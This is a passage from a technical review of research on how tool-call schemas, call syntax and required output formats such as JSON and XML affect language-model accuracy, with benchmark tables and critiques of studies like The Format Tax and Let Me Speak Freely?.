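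Merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered scores by a median of 19 points according to the paper's text, though the scores in its table give a median of 17. The loss ranged from 1 point to 79, depending on where the merged tool put its arguments. Liu and colleagues tried three arrangements. In the first, the arguments have prefixes, as in the listing above. In the second, they all go into one shared object without prefixes, a format that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, also uses. In the third, each function has its own object, and the model selects a function by filling in that object. The table shows the change from the original schema, in points.

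| Model | Original | Prefixed | Shared object | One object each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |

When tools were merged, Gemma-4-12B completed no tasks with prefixed arguments but came within 3 points of its original score when each function had its own object. The two Qwen3 models did worst with separate objects. A developer therefore cannot rely on one model's results to choose a safe way to merge tools for another.

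The shared object hurt every model, but missing information may explain part of the loss. In the paper's excerpt, the object lists `zone`, `mode`, `temperature` and `heat_to` together without marking which belong to `set_thermostat`. The prefixed version does mark this. Unless the full definitions repeat that information elsewhere, some of Qwen3.5-27B's 64-point loss comes from missing information, as did the errors after the K2 Team's code dropped the `dob` field.

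The choice of functions to merge matters too. When Liu and colleagues merged all 168 functions into 12 tools, seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher with functions grouped by domain than with functions grouped at random. Giving the domain groups meaningful names added at most 10 points. Models usually scored lower when one schema mixed the three argument arrangements than they did on average when the three were used separately, so a developer who has to merge tools should probably arrange the arguments the same way throughout.

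### Why the closed models lost points

The closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, were each run once per schema in September 2026. Both models' scores varied by 32 points across equivalent schemas. They were weakest when tools were merged by class and when tool names were prefixed with domain names.

Both of those schemas list the functions of all 12 domains, whereas the original lists only the 13 to 18 tools of the relevant domain. For the open models, Liu and colleagues ran a control that lists all 168 tools under their original names. Qwen3-4B scored 71% in the control and 70% with the domain names added, so the longer list caused almost all of its loss. They did not run this control on the closed models. Much of the 32 points may therefore come from the longer list, which also gives a model more wrong tools to choose from.

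Even a few extra tools can lower accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) added an average of three related tools to each of 200 BFCL requests. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7.5 points across nine models from 2024.

The abstract of *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reports results ranging from complete failure to 97% "depending solely on the schema". That range probably combines different models, because the closed models' scores changed by only 32 points and no open model in the main comparison scored above 84% with the original schema. Gemma-4-12B's fall from 79% to zero better shows how much a single model's score can change.

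### When one action takes several calls

Transactions and schema discovery caused the largest drops in score for most of the seven older open models, often to near zero. On schema discovery, six of the seven scored between 3% and 29%. Scores varied even within a model family. With transactions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 77%, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 25%. Reference resolution also adds a call, but models that handled the extra call scored at least as well as before.

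Longer sequences of calls have more chances for a mistake, whatever their layout. The average task in the study has 2.8 actions with 2.4 arguments each, which takes about 12 calls with transactions instead of 3. If each call had an independent 98% chance of being right, a sequence of 3 would succeed 94% of the time and one of 12 only 78%. This effect could account for part of Qwen3-4B's drop from 77% to 28%, but not most of it.

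In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, replacing one combined lookup with a chain of three lowered success by 86 points. This test measures how well the model carries information from one call to the next, as well as its sensitivity to layout.

Only the newest open models, two from the Qwen3.5 family, handled both protocols well. Liu and colleagues ran those two with their reasoning mode on, which the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models lack, so the improvement could come from reasoning before each call or from better training on tools.

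### The right action in the wrong form

Liu and colleagues wrote rules that sort each failed attempt into one of seven failure modes, because a low score does not show what went wrong.

| Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|
| Livelock | The model kept retrying or asking questions until it reached the turn limit |
| Transaction handle | The model broke the sequence of opening, filling in and confirming |
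| Rejected and stuck | The model made an invalid call and did not recover |
| Wrong class | The model sent the call to a merged tool for another group of functions |
| Under-execution | The model left out a required action, without any rejected call |
| Over-execution | The model carried out too many actions |
| Wrong arguments | The model chose the right functions but gave a wrong value |

The type of failure depended heavily on the schema. Full merging led mostly to rejected calls, transactions mostly to broken sequences, and schema discovery mostly to wrong arguments, which produce no error message. Two other failures were each specific to one model. Qwen2.5-7B carried out too many actions under almost every schema, and Gemma-4-12B retried endlessly with any merged tool.

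As a check on the rules, three language models classified 150 failed attempts without seeing the rules' labels. Where a majority of the models agreed and the comparison was possible, their label matched the rule's in 77% of cases. This agreement is high enough for comparing totals, but too low for relying on the label of a single attempt.

A rejected call can still specify the right action. For example, a model may call `set_thermostat` with the correct zone, mode and temperature when the schema offers only the merged `execute` tool. A program can still match this call to the intended action. Liu and colleagues reran every schema, executing such calls instead of rejecting them. If the score rises, the extra successes are cases where the model chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form.

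With full merging, this restored 69 of the 70 points Qwen3-30B-A3B had lost and 38 of the 41 Qwen3-4B had lost. Both models kept calling tools by their original names, although those names now appeared only as values of an argument. Most of these calls would have worked if the program had accepted the old names. Gemma-4-12B regained almost nothing, so its failures were different.

Accepting invalid calls can also lower a score. Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher on the merge by class when the environment rejected invalid calls. A rejection lets the model try again, while running the decoded call immediately may carry out a wrong action.

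### The same rewrites on existing benchmarks

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. Full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to 6% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, but by 1 point on the simulated tasks.

Unlike in the simulated tasks, the benchmark software dropped every invalid call without returning an error message or allowing a second try. The model's strong results on the simulated tasks may have depended on error messages, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Either way, a schema that works well in a scaffold with clear error messages may fail in one without them.

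Removing descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 23 points on BFCL, compared with at most 4 points on the simulated tasks, where the tool names are more informative. Scores with nested or reordered arguments stayed within 10 points of the original on every benchmark. Most of the transaction results were also mild for this model, with losses of 3 points on BFCL and 10 on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Results outside the simulation therefore support the claim that merging is risky and that small rewrites inside a tool are fairly safe, as long as the descriptions stay.

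### Ten models in five scaffolds

Tool-call syntax can change while the tools stay the same. Coding assistants often describe their own syntax in the system prompt, and the model must follow it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* tests whether models write calls exactly as the scaffold requires, using prompts and tool-call formats from five scaffolds.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
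| GLM-4.7 | 0% | 100% | 69.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 24% | 100% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 84% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 48% | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 57.4% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 98% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 91.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83% | 98% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 100% | 93.7% |

The Qwen Team designed and ran the test, and it also developed one of the ten models, Qwen3-Coder-Next. It used feedback from its in-house benchmarks to improve that model, so the model's narrow range is weak evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar scaffold. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without that advantage. The report does not match the scores to named scaffolds or give the number of questions. The other nine models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

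GLM-4.7's zero probably reflects one repeated mismatch, such as a marker that the scaffold does not accept, because a model that made only occasional errors would get some calls right. The model can work with different scaffolds. In the same report, it scores 74.2%, 70.4% and 70.6% in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A developer who chose a model by its average score in the format test could reject one that works well in the scaffold they actually use.

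### Code inside a JSON string

Coding tools often take a whole file as one argument. Suppose that a model has to save these three lines:

```python
def greet(name):
    print("Hello, " + name)
    return "done\n"
```

In a JSON call, the code becomes one long string:

```json
{"content": "def greet(name):\n    print(\"Hello, \" + name)\n    return \"done\\n\""}
```

The model has to write seven escapes: two for the line breaks, four for the quotation marks and one for the backslash in the last line. If it omits the backslash before a quotation mark, the string ends too early and the JSON is invalid. A mistake in the last line is harder to catch, because the JSON is still valid if the model writes `\n` instead of `\\n`. The parser then puts a real line break in the middle of a Python string, and the saved file will not run.

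The Qwen Team's XML style leaves the code unchanged:

```text
<parameter=content>
def greet(name):
    print("Hello, " + name)
    return "done\n"
</parameter>
```

A parser could also make mistakes with this style by reading a closing tag inside the code as the end of the argument, but few files contain that tag, while nearly every file contains line breaks and quotation marks.

### XML and JSON on Terminal-Bench 2.0

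If escaping were a serious obstacle, models should complete more tasks with XML. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives results for both notations with the same scaffold, Terminus 2, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

| Model | XML | JSON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% | 57.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 0.0 |
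| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.8% | 39.3% | −4.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.9% | 37.1% | +7.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.8% | 49.4% | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2% | 36.2% | −2.0 |

The average difference is 1.4 points in favour of JSON, far too small to distinguish from chance with 89 tasks. Even the largest of the six differences, Kimi K2.5's 10.6 points, is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent.

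The results also don't consistently follow the models' own conventions. GLM-4.7 puts arguments in tags and did better with XML, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on an XML style and did slightly worse with it. The table doesn't show that either notation is better in general. It also doesn't rule out a benefit from XML for long files, since many of an agent's commands are short and need little escaping.

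### What BFCL can show about format

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the Berkeley group's software package, lists "Agentic Format Sensitivity" as the third part of BFCL version 4, after web search and memory. According to the unofficial *bfcl guide*, the leaderboard reports this result separately and gives it no weight in the total score. A model could therefore rank first on version 4 while being highly sensitive to format.

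Other evaluation software may leave out the format-sensitivity test. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes format sensitivity as part of the benchmark, but its 22 listed subsets add up to the full 5,106 samples, and none of them is for format. Anyone who cites a V4 score as evidence of robustness to format should therefore also report the separate format-sensitivity result.

The rest of BFCL can still help an evaluator compare formats, as long as the scorer treats them equally. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes a scorer that converts each call into a syntax tree, a structured record of its parts, and compares the trees. This removes differences in spacing, but other harmless differences can remain.

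In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026), the standard scorer fails a JSON call that labels the tool's name `function` instead of `name`, even when the tool and arguments are correct. When a 14-billion-parameter model received extra instructions, 48 of its answers went from right to wrong under this scorer. When the researchers ignored the label, 35 of the 48 were right.

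A scorer can also reject correct argument values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded BFCL requests and found that 70% to 90% of the resulting errors were mismatched values. They attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the scorer. For one weather request, it accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL". If a model loses points under a new call syntax, evaluators should first check whether the scorer rejected correct values.

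*Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact notations, could change only the input on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, because the evaluator for those tasks requires calls written in Python.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares JSON calls with calls written as Python programs. Its test functions simply return their arguments, so the comparison measures only whether the model writes the arguments correctly, which does not guarantee that it would complete a task. Some of the tests have only 31 to 52 items per condition, which gives each score a standard error of up to 9 points.

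### Do plain-text calls gain 18 points?

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, report that replacing JSON tool calls with plain text raised average accuracy across ten models from 69.1% to 87.5%. In their method, the model first reasons about the request, then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A parser runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step writes the reply to the user.

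None of the tools takes arguments, so the model only has to choose the right ones. This leaves out most of what makes a JSON call hard to write, including escaping. The 6,400 trials also use only 32 different requests, 16 about a music venue and 16 about mental health, repeated across models and prompts.

The comparison changes much more than the syntax. The plain-text prompt includes instructions to think first and decide whether to use each tool, along with an example of the output. The baseline uses each provider's built-in tool calling, without a separate step for choosing tools. A fair test of syntax would keep the separate step and the instructions, and change only `Talk to a Human – YES` to `{"talk_to_human": true}`.

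Requests that need several tools probably explain part of the gain. Of the 32 requests, 14 were of this kind, and the model had to name exactly the right set of tools in a single reply. A model that made at most one call per reply could score no more than 18 out of 32, or 56%, even though in ordinary use it could make the next call after seeing the first result. Johnson and colleagues found that requests for several tools failed more often with built-in calling.

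Two models also raise the average gain substantially. Kimi K2 went from 40% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout from 38% to 72%, while the other eight gained about 12 points on average. Johnson and colleagues ran all the open models through one hosting company. A fault in that company's template or parser, like those an engineer found when running Kimi K2 on vLLM, could have lowered the baseline.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), a replication on 14 models, found a smaller gain of 14.9 points, from 47.4% with structured calls to 62.3%. The replication counted a condition as 0% correct if at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in errors. Without this correction, structured calls scored 51.9% and the gain was 10.4 points.

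The uncorrected figure includes a condition that scored 100% on only four trials, because the other 76 ended in errors. The corrected figure counts those errors as wrong tool choices, although they may have come from the service. Excluding such conditions for both methods would have been fairer.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little or nothing in the replication, or did worse with plain text. The replication gives their inclusion as a reason for its smaller average gain, but the original study also included both models and found gains of 6 and 12 points. The plain-text method's accuracy was 25 points lower in the replication than in the original, a larger difference than the gain in either study. The replication used a partly different set of models and did not have the original testing code. The two studies suggest that a separate yes-or-no step can help some models choose among simple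 tools, but they give little evidence that plain text is a better syntax for calls with arguments.

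## Requiring JSON, XML or YAML in the answer

Developers often want a model's final answer in a structured format, so that a program can store it or pass it on without searching through prose. The format tax is a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy when a structured format is required. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems in prose and 74% in JSON, its format tax is 6 points. A negative tax means the model was more accurate with the structured format.

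Published results range from losses of more than 60 points to gains of more than 40, and both extremes come from the same study. They are hard to compare because a required format can lower accuracy in three ways. The instruction to use the format can change how the model works on the problem. Constrained decoding can block tokens that the model would have used to reach the right answer. And the order of the fields can make the model answer before it has done any reasoning. Each cause needs its own comparison:

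| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The instruction | A free-form prompt and a JSON prompt, both without blocking |
| Constrained decoding | The same JSON prompt with and without blocking |
| Field order | Reasoning before the answer and after it, with everything else the same |

### How blocking tokens can change an answer

Constrained decoding gives the blocked tokens a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

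P′(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) × v(token) / Z

Here v is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if not, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 7 pencils, and the prompt asks how many are left. The reply must be a JSON object with a single whole number. After the model has written `{"answer": `, it would continue in one of these ways if nothing were blocked:

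| Continuation | Probability | Valid JSON? |
|---|---|---|
| `36 - 7 = 29}` | 57% | No |
| `29}` | 40% | Yes |
| `36}` | 3% | Yes |

Without blocking, 97% of the replies end in the right number, although more than half of them would crash a strict JSON reader. With blocking, the first token is still 36 in 60% of cases, because 36 is a valid number. The model would nearly always follow it with a minus sign, but the grammar now allows only the closing brace. The reply in those cases becomes `{"answer": 36}`, and accuracy falls from 97% to 40%.

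This happens because the decoder checks one token at a time and can't detect that 36 was the start of a calculation. A better method would discard only the invalid complete replies and rescale the model's probabilities for the valid ones. The right answer would then have a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.03), or 93%. Real outputs have too many possible replies to do this exactly, so researchers use approximations.

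Errors in the software that enforces an output format can lower accuracy further. According to .txt's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, two widely used programs, XGrammar and llguidance, wrongly blocked or allowed tokens millions of times across 5,047 schemas, and could lower accuracy on BFCL below the unconstrained score. The company's own program made no provable errors, but because .txt sells it, someone else should repeat the test.

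The effect of constrained decoding may also depend on a model's training. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that it often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on text-generation tasks.

### Answering before reasoning

In the pencil example, the model had nowhere to write its calculation. A reasoning field solves this, but only if it comes before the answer. Here are two schemas for the same sum, each with a reply that fits it:

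```text
Answer first
  schema  {"answer": <number>, "reasoning": "<steps>"}
  reply   {"answer": 36, "reasoning": "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 - 7 = 29."}

Reason first
  schema  {"reasoning": "<steps>", "answer": <number>}
  reply   {"reasoning": "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 - 7 = 29.", "answer": 29}
```

A program can read either version, but in the answer-first reply the correct calculation comes too late to affect the answer.

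*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large tests of whether requiring an output format lowers accuracy. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.7% with free-form answers and 1.8% in JSON mode, a setting that makes the service return valid JSON. Every JSON-mode reply gave the answer before the reasoning.

Leaving out the reasoning altogether can be nearly as harmful. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition mathematics problems. It scored 56.3% with free-form answers, 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field, and 58.7% when a reasoning field came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.7% with the answer-only schema. It is very unlikely to have solved such problems without working, so it may have written its reasoning outside the JSON.

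### The dispute of 2024

Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine wordings of each prompt. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models. In the middle columns, the prompt specified a reasoning field and an answer field. In the last column, it specified JSON but didn't name any fields.

| Model | Free-form | JSON | XML | YAML | JSON, fields not named |
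|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 49.3% | 45.1% | 73.9% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 48.9% | 56.7% | 46.1% | 64.7% |

They concluded that format restrictions significantly harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. They also argued that parsing errors were not the main cause, because some large losses came with almost no such errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that argument, since it lost 27 points with JSON while only 0.1% of its replies failed to parse. But 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies failed to parse, which could account for nearly all of its 63-point loss. Llama lost 26 points, and 23% of its JSON replies failed to parse.

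On a medical classification task with 49 possible diagnoses, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 41.6% with free-form answers to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by limiting the possible answers.

Later that year, Kurt replied for .txt in *Say What You Mean*. The company makes the Outlines library for constrained decoding and has a commercial interest in the question, since it also markets a structured-output product called dotjson. Kurt's main objection was nevertheless easy to check. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields, whereas the free-form prompt specified the layout of the reply.

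Kurt also objected to using a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of free-form replies, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of cases, the second model in 57%, and a few looser patterns in 61%. A lenient parser like this hides the problem that structured output is meant to solve.

With better prompts, Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B:

| Task | "Unstructured" | "Structured" |
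|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt called these gains a clear sign that structured generation does not hurt performance. But on GSM8K and the last-letter task, the "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON, just without blocking tokens that would break the format, so the comparison measures the effect of constrained decoding and not of asking for JSON. The gains are also small, and the four points on the last-letter task amount to 6 of its 150 questions.

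In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) repeated the tests with a prompt that let the model reason in ordinary text before giving its answer on a final line. Kurt's conclusion held for Llama, where the differences were at most 4 points and mostly favoured JSON. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well with and without JSON on GSM8K and the last-letter task, but not on shuffled objects, where it had to track who holds what after a series of swaps.

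| GPT-4o-mini, shuffled objects | Free-form | Function calling | JSON mode | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 95.1% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Three solved examples | 92.7% | 69.5% | 62.6% | 65.9% |

Castillo improved the prompts further but could not eliminate the performance gap. So Kurt was right that much of the evidence in *Let Me Speak Freely?* was faulty, but wrong to conclude that requiring a structured format does not reduce performance.

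### *The Format Tax*: ten models and four formats

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) separated the effects of the instruction and the blocking across many models, which neither side had done before. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones, asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), but not YAML.

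Three of the four tasks test reasoning: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth, WritingBench, is a set of open-ended writing assignments. The sample schemas for MATH-500 put the reasoning before the answer, so field order is unlikely to have caused the losses there. A reply counted as correct if the answer was right, even if the format was invalid. For mathematics, a language model compared the answers, because a stricter program had missed correct answers and inflated the average loss from 6.6 to 10.1 points.

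The table shows the average change from free-form accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, in points, with the models' reasoning mode off.

| Model | Free-form | Instruction only | Instruction and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
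| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open models, Lee and colleagues tested every combination of model, task and format, with and without blocking, for a total of 144 cells. Accuracy differed significantly from free-form accuracy in 76 cells and was lower in 72 of those. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant differences. The 72 losses are not independent, because all eight cells for one model and task share the same free-form baseline. But a few baselines that were high by chance can't explain losses this common across six models.

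Losses were statistically significant most often in mathematics, in 40 of 48 comparisons. On GPQA, only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant change in either direction, partly because it has fewer than half as many questions.

### How much comes from the prompt

Lee and colleagues compared identical prompts with and without blocking to separate the two causes. The instruction alone lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the instruction alone.

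Giving the models a grammar, solved examples or both did not remove most of the loss. It is therefore unlikely that they simply misunderstood the required format, as Llama may have done when told to use an unnamed tool.

In some settings, blocking lowered scores by more than the 1.6-point average. On mathematics in JSON, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points without blocking and 11.0 with it. In XML, blocking added 4 to 8 points to the loss for five of the six. Part of the XML loss may come from the researchers' grammar, which bans angle brackets everywhere inside the text, so a model could not write "y > 0" in its reasoning. XML itself allows ">" in ordinary text, so a less strict grammar might have done less harm.

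Blocking can still be worthwhile for a developer who needs valid output. Across the open models, it raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Those accuracy figures include right answers in broken JSON, so a product that has to discard broken JSON would probably do much better with blocking.

Lee and colleagues also examined why the instruction matters. The structured replies were usually shorter than the free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens. When the two replies differed greatly in length, in either direction, a correct free-form answer was more likely to become wrong in the structured reply. This fits the idea that the format cuts the reasoning short or redirects it. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, because harder questions are easier to get wrong and tend to need longer replies, which can differ more in length.

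When a format was required, the open models answered incorrectly about a quarter of the questions they had got right in free form, with or without blocking. The study randomly sampled only one reply per question, so it is unknown how many of these changes came from the format rather than from random variation between replies.

### Closed models and one collapse

Without blocking, the three newer closed models had little or no format tax, and they often did better on the logic puzzles with a format. GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points on these puzzles. Lee and colleagues examined 100 such improvements for each of GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, and found that most of the free-form failures were genuine reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the models work through the clues.

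A weak free-form baseline can also make a required format appear to improve results. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-form replies to the puzzles, whereas a required reasoning field made it write something before answering. When the researchers excluded the guesses, three of the model's four apparent gains disappeared or became losses. Some of the closed models' gains could also come from having to write out their reasoning, and those gains could hide a small loss caused by the format itself.

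Blocking had a large effect on GPT-5.4-nano in every format except JSON. On mathematics in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points with blocking and by 3 points without it. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and blocking, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. According to Lee and colleagues, the likely reason is that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

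### Answering first and formatting second

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting in one reply, a developer can separate the two. For the pencil problem, a first call to the model would contain only the question, and the model might reply:

```text
There are 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. After selling 7, the shop has 29 left.
```

A second call would contain the question, this reply and the schema. The model now has little to do except copy the calculation and the number into the right fields:

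```json
{"reasoning": "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 - 7 = 29.", "answer": 29}
```

Tam and colleagues tried the same idea in 2024 and found that accuracy stayed close to the free-form score for most models. In *The Format Tax*, the two-pass method was significantly better than the single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons with open models and significantly worse in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. The next table gives the change from the free-form score, averaged over formats and prompts.

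| Model | Mathematics, one pass | Mathematics, two passes | Science, one pass | Science, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | −5 | +7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 | +8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | −5 | +4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | −8 | −7 |

Several two-pass scores are higher than the corresponding free-form scores. Copying an answer into JSON can't make it more accurate, so the models must have changed some answers in the second pass. The second prompt included the question, so they could finish or correct the first reply. Part of the 6.8-point gain therefore comes from a second attempt at the problem. To measure that part, an evaluator could add a second free-form pass and compare its score.

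A second pass can also lower scores. Qwen3-8B lost 36 points on the logic puzzles when it had to produce LaTeX from a grammar without examples, but gained 4.5 points when the prompt had examples and no grammar. The method also needs two calls and roughly twice as many tokens.

A model's reasoning mode can separate solving the problem from formatting the answer in a single call, because the model works through the problem before it starts the formatted reply. With this mode on, requiring a format lowered the open models' average scores on the reasoning tasks by at most 3 points. Turning it on significantly improved accuracy on formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles.

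### Writing quality and variety

Reasoning mode did not have the same benefit for writing. In the WritingBench results for five models, asking for LaTeX lowered quality scores by 5 to 16 points with reasoning mode off and by 7 to 19 points with it on. The markup itself does not seem to have caused the judging model to give lower scores, since removing the LaTeX commands before judging changed the scores little. With reasoning mode off, using two passes reduced the loss for all five models, to between 0.5 and 7 points.

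Requiring a structured format can also make answers more alike without making them wrong, which an accuracy benchmark would not detect. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree." Requiring a structured format lowered the average surprisal of the answers, which is higher for rarer answers, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, and all six moved towards the most common answers. Surprisal fell by 1.31 bits for the model with the most unusual answers.

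### Does the loss depend on spare capacity?

Two months after *The Format Tax*, Fan offered a different explanation, that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, so a strong model can handle both while a model near its limit makes mistakes. Fan tested instructions, JSON mode and function calling on four closed models, but not constrained decoding with a strict grammar.

Much of the evidence comes from a very demanding schema. To solve one problem, the model has to restate it, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values, name possible pitfalls, describe and check every step, and propose another method of verification. Fan also wrote three lighter schemas, one of which has only an answer field. The others appear here, with accuracy on the 100 hard mathematics problems:

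| Model | Free-form | Light: reasoning and answer | Medium: approach, steps and answer | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With the light schema, no model lost more than a point, even though GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could solve fewer than 60% of the problems. Requiring a format therefore doesn't always lower a model's score on problems near the limit of its ability, because the size of the schema also matters.

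In the main experiment, Haiku scored 88.7% in free form and 52.5% with the heavy schema, a loss of 36.2 points. The heavy schema makes replies longer, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached its 2,048-token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought the heavy-schema score up to 84.0% and cut the loss to 4.7 points. Most of the original loss therefore came from cut-off replies, which a developer can prevent by raising the limit.

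Fan's most useful addition is a control that asks for the same sections and details in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of the extra work. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% in free form, 53.7% with detailed prose and 34.3% with heavy JSON. None of its JSON replies were cut off, so the 19-point difference between detailed prose and JSON is good evidence that the format itself lowered the score, at least for this model and schema.

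Haiku's results do not support the same conclusion. It scored 84.0% with heavy JSON and the larger token limit, compared with 80.7% with detailed prose in the main experiment. These figures give no evidence that JSON lowers its score when replies have enough room.

Fan also tested delayed formatting, in which the model reasons freely and then writes JSON in the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% with the heavy schema to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%. But the delayed version also used a much simpler schema, close to the medium one in the table. Haiku did just as well with the medium schema and no delay, so the simpler schema may explain its entire gain. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with the medium schema, so the delay probably helped that model.

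A later result weakens the claim that strong models can handle a heavy schema. When Fan repeated the heavy-schema test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but a developer using the service at the time of the repeat would have seen a loss of about 30 points.

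Fan also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 10 problems only in free form and 3 only in JSON, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Pooling these results with GPQA gives p = 0.02, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data, and adding a third benchmark raises p to 0.17.

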